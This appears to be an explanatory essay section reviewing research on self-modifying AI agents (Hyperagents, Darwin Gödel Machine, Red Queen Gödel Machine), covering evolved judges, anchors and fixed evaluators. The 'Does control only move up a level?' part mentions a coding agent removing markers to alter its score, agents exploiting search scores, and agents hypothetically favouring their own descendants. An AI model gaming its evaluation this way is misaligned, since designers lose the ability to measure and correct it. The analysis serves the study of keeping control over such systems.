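An agent evolved to write better poems might not get better at editing itself. Even in coding, the Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, hand-written procedure to tell each agent how to look for improvements. A hyperagent removes this restriction by combining two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the assigned task, and the meta agent can rewrite any part of the program, including itself. The first meta agent's entire instruction is to "modify any part of the codebase" at a given location.

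*Hyperagents* tests this on programming, paper review, reward design and Olympiad math grading. In paper review, the agent reads a paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. The table shows median test scores over five runs in which the search worked on paper review and reward design together.

| | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0.000 | 0.000 |
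| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

The improvement in paper review is exaggerated because the first agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. Part of the gain came from learning that format. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted version could also be due to chance. The clearest finding is that hyperagents did about as well as that version without anyone adapting the procedure for each task. In programming, they improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had.

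The researchers tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements by running each one, unchanged, for 50 rounds on mathematical grading, which the agents had not seen before. The original meta agent produced a median gain of zero. Evolved meta agents produced a gain of 0.62 when they started from the original task agent, while moving only the evolved task agent produced 0.10. The procedure for making changes was therefore the useful part. Evolved meta agents kept records of earlier scores and notes on failures. One detected that a reviewer was accepting 99% of papers, and the reviewer's accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after the correction.

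The advantage of starting with evolved code may be mostly a head start. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, those that started with evolved code reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In all the main experiments, people fixed the evaluator, the tasks, the language model and the rule for choosing parents. That rule, which resembles ShinkaEvolve's weighted selection, gives an agent with score s and n working offspring a weight of

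1/(1 + e^(−10(s − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where m is the average of the three highest scores. Suppose three agents score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and have four, zero and one offspring. Their chances of being the next parent are 19%, 64% and 17%, so the search will probably try the middle agent, which has no offspring yet.

In a separate trial, the agents could rewrite this rule, which initially chose parents at random. In each round, the newest agent's code chose the parents. In every run, the agents soon came up with versions of a standard method that balances choosing high scorers against trying neglected options. The average test score was 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the hand-written one. The trial shows that agents can write sensible selection rules, but none of these differences was statistically significant, so it doesn't show that their rules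 are better. The evaluator stayed fixed in this trial too.

### Judges that evolve

A fixed evaluator can stop being useful as candidates improve. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran a search in which a writer agent produced research papers and a fixed model judge reviewed them. By the end, the judge accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, so the search could not use its verdicts to choose between writers. Its approval was also weak evidence that the papers were good, because the same judge was right only 78% of the time on real papers with known decisions.

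Their system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, also evolves the judge. Each candidate is a program that contains a writer, a reviewer and a meta agent that can edit all three. One frozen reviewer at a time scores the papers from every writer. Meanwhile, the search tests new reviewers on an anchor, a fixed set of real papers that a conference accepted or rejected. At certain checkpoints, the reviewer that does best on the anchor replaces the frozen one.

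The comparison uses a deliberately low estimate of each reviewer's true accuracy, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F are the numbers of right and wrong answers. A reviewer that is right on 5 papers out of 5 scores 0.61, while one that is right on 45 out of 50 scores 0.80, so a reviewer rarely wins because of a short lucky streak.

Iacob and colleagues explain why the reviewer is frozen in an account published by their Cambridge laboratory in July 2026. The search can detect improvement only if the standard stays fixed long enough to compare candidates. If the reviewer changed after every paper, a writer could rise in the ranking because an easier reviewer had scored its paper. For the same reason, the software deletes all the old reviewer's scores when a new reviewer takes over. In a run that kept the old scores, the new reviewer hardly changed the ranking.

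Freezing also saves money, because papers must be rescored after each replacement. The gap between checkpoints doubles each time, which limits total rescoring to twice the number of evaluations in the search.

The anchor keeps reviewers from succeeding merely by approving of the writers they evolved with. Without it, a reviewer that accepted everything would do well, and so would any writer. Iacob and colleagues therefore think some fixed ground truth must always remain part of the test for reviewers.

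A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from the new system's evolved writer, compared with 21.8% from a writer that had evolved under a fixed reviewer with about the same amount of search. One of the four reviewers came from the new system, but the gap is similar without it (42.0% and 25.7%). No human experts assessed the papers, and the writers may have adapted to what automated reviewers accept.

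The evidence on mathematical proofs is weaker. The best evolved prover scored 4.33 out of 7 from a panel of graders, and a human-designed system for Olympiad problems scored 4.07. The panel included a grader that Iacob and colleagues had evolved themselves. Without that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

The researchers also used the checkpoints to correct a bias toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted these at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human papers. In the new system, after each replacement, the researchers collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The final reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and about 30% of the AI ones. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the fixed-evaluator reviewer.

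Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, which nobody checked. The score used to choose reviewers gave half its weight to accepting good human papers, a quarter to rejecting bad human papers and a quarter to rejecting the collected AI papers. A reviewer lost points for accepting any of those AI papers, even a good one. In this case, the researchers changed the criterion by choosing this rule, and evolution produced a reviewer that fitted it.

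Evolved reviewers consist partly of written instructions, so people can read how their standards change. One code reviewer acquired the rule "If evidence is balanced, prefer pass". The final paper reviewer acquired a list of reasons to reject. A designer who disagrees with such a rule can remove it, as with evolved prompts.

### Does control only move up a level?

These systems leave less and less in the designer's hands, but all of them still have a fixed standard.

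| System | What it can edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | The reward function | The score for the trained robot |
| Evolved measures of interestingness | The measure that guides the search for concepts | The known mathematics used to score the measure |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's prompts, tools and workflow | The benchmark, the choice of parents and the procedure for proposing changes |
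| Hyperagents | All of an agent's code, including the procedure for proposing changes | The benchmark and, except in one trial, the choice of parents |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | All of an agent's code, including the reviewers that can become the next judge | The anchor and the rules for replacing judges |

The argument works well for the jumping robot. The height score is simple, it measures what the designer wants, and the reward function can't change it. A bad reward function produces a robot that doesn't jump, so the search discards that function.

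Even then, a designer who writes only the task score and leaves the reward function to the model gives up some influence over how a robot moves. The designer still decides what the robot should achieve, but when several gaits score equally well, the model's tendencies in writing rewards help determine which one the robot learns.

The argument fails if lower levels can alter the top-level score or the records used to compute it, as the coding agent did when it removed the markers. *Hyperagents* keeps the evaluator outside the editable code partly for this reason, and hides the final test tasks from the agents. The researchers note that an agent can still exploit the scores used during the search.

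If agents choose the parents, an agent could also favour its own descendants whatever their scores, and its lineage would spread through a form of endogenous fitness. The researchers could still use the benchmark to pick the final agent, but the benchmark would no longer determine which agents reproduce. In the trial, the agents wrote selection rules based mainly on performance, with bonuses for exploration and diversity. The setup did not reward an agent for favouring its own lineage over many generations, and about 100 rounds would leave little time for such behaviour to evolve.

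A fixed score also gives little control if it measures the wrong thing. In paper review, agents earn points for agreeing with past conference decisions, so they can learn the biases in those decisions as well as the good judgement, and an agent that improves its own method of improvement will learn those biases faster. Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about coding benchmarks. They note that these benchmarks may omit qualities such as safety, so repeated self-modification could amplify a fault the score doesn't measure.

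Some tasks have no top score. The Red Queen Gödel Machine has a fixed anchor for testing reviewers but none for testing writers. People's decisions influence the reviewer, which in turn influences the writer. The reviewer also has to judge AI-written papers, but the anchor contains only human-written ones, so good performance on the anchor may not carry over to AI-written papers.

In programming, an evolved reviewer's verdicts can be checked against ordinary tests, which show which programs work. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, Iacob and colleagues evolved a code reviewer alongside a coder. They promoted reviewers for telling good code changes from bad ones on an anchor, then compared the reviewers' verdicts during the search with the test results. Reviewers improved on the anchor but remained poor judges of the changes the search produced. Before the last replacement, every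 promoted reviewer accepted more than 80% of the changes that failed the tests. The final reviewer accepted 21% of the failing changes, but only 35% of the passing ones.

The evolved coder still solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a coder evolved without a reviewer. Iacob and colleagues attribute this to the extra signal from the reviewer. However, the difference is only 23 versus 21 tasks out of 28, from one search each. The winning coder also appeared after only three replacements, and the reviewers promoted by then had accepted more than 90% of failing changes, so their verdicts can't have helped much. If the difference is real, a likelier explanation is that work on the reviewer also improved code it shared with the coder, since 83% of the accepted code edits affected both.

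The coder was also scored by fixed tests, which limited the damage a poor reviewer could do, but the paper writer had no fixed score. For a system without one, a designer could have people read a sample of the papers at each checkpoint and add their verdicts to the anchor. Reviewers would then be tested on the kind of work they judge.

Iacob and colleagues see another limit in the anchor, which stops reviewers from drifting but also restricts them to distinctions it can already measure. They would like to add richer objectives and keep the anchor only as a safeguard, as they did with the AI-written papers. But if people write the added objectives, they have to decide what the anchor leaves out, and if a model writes them, the anchor can't be used to check whether the model chose well.
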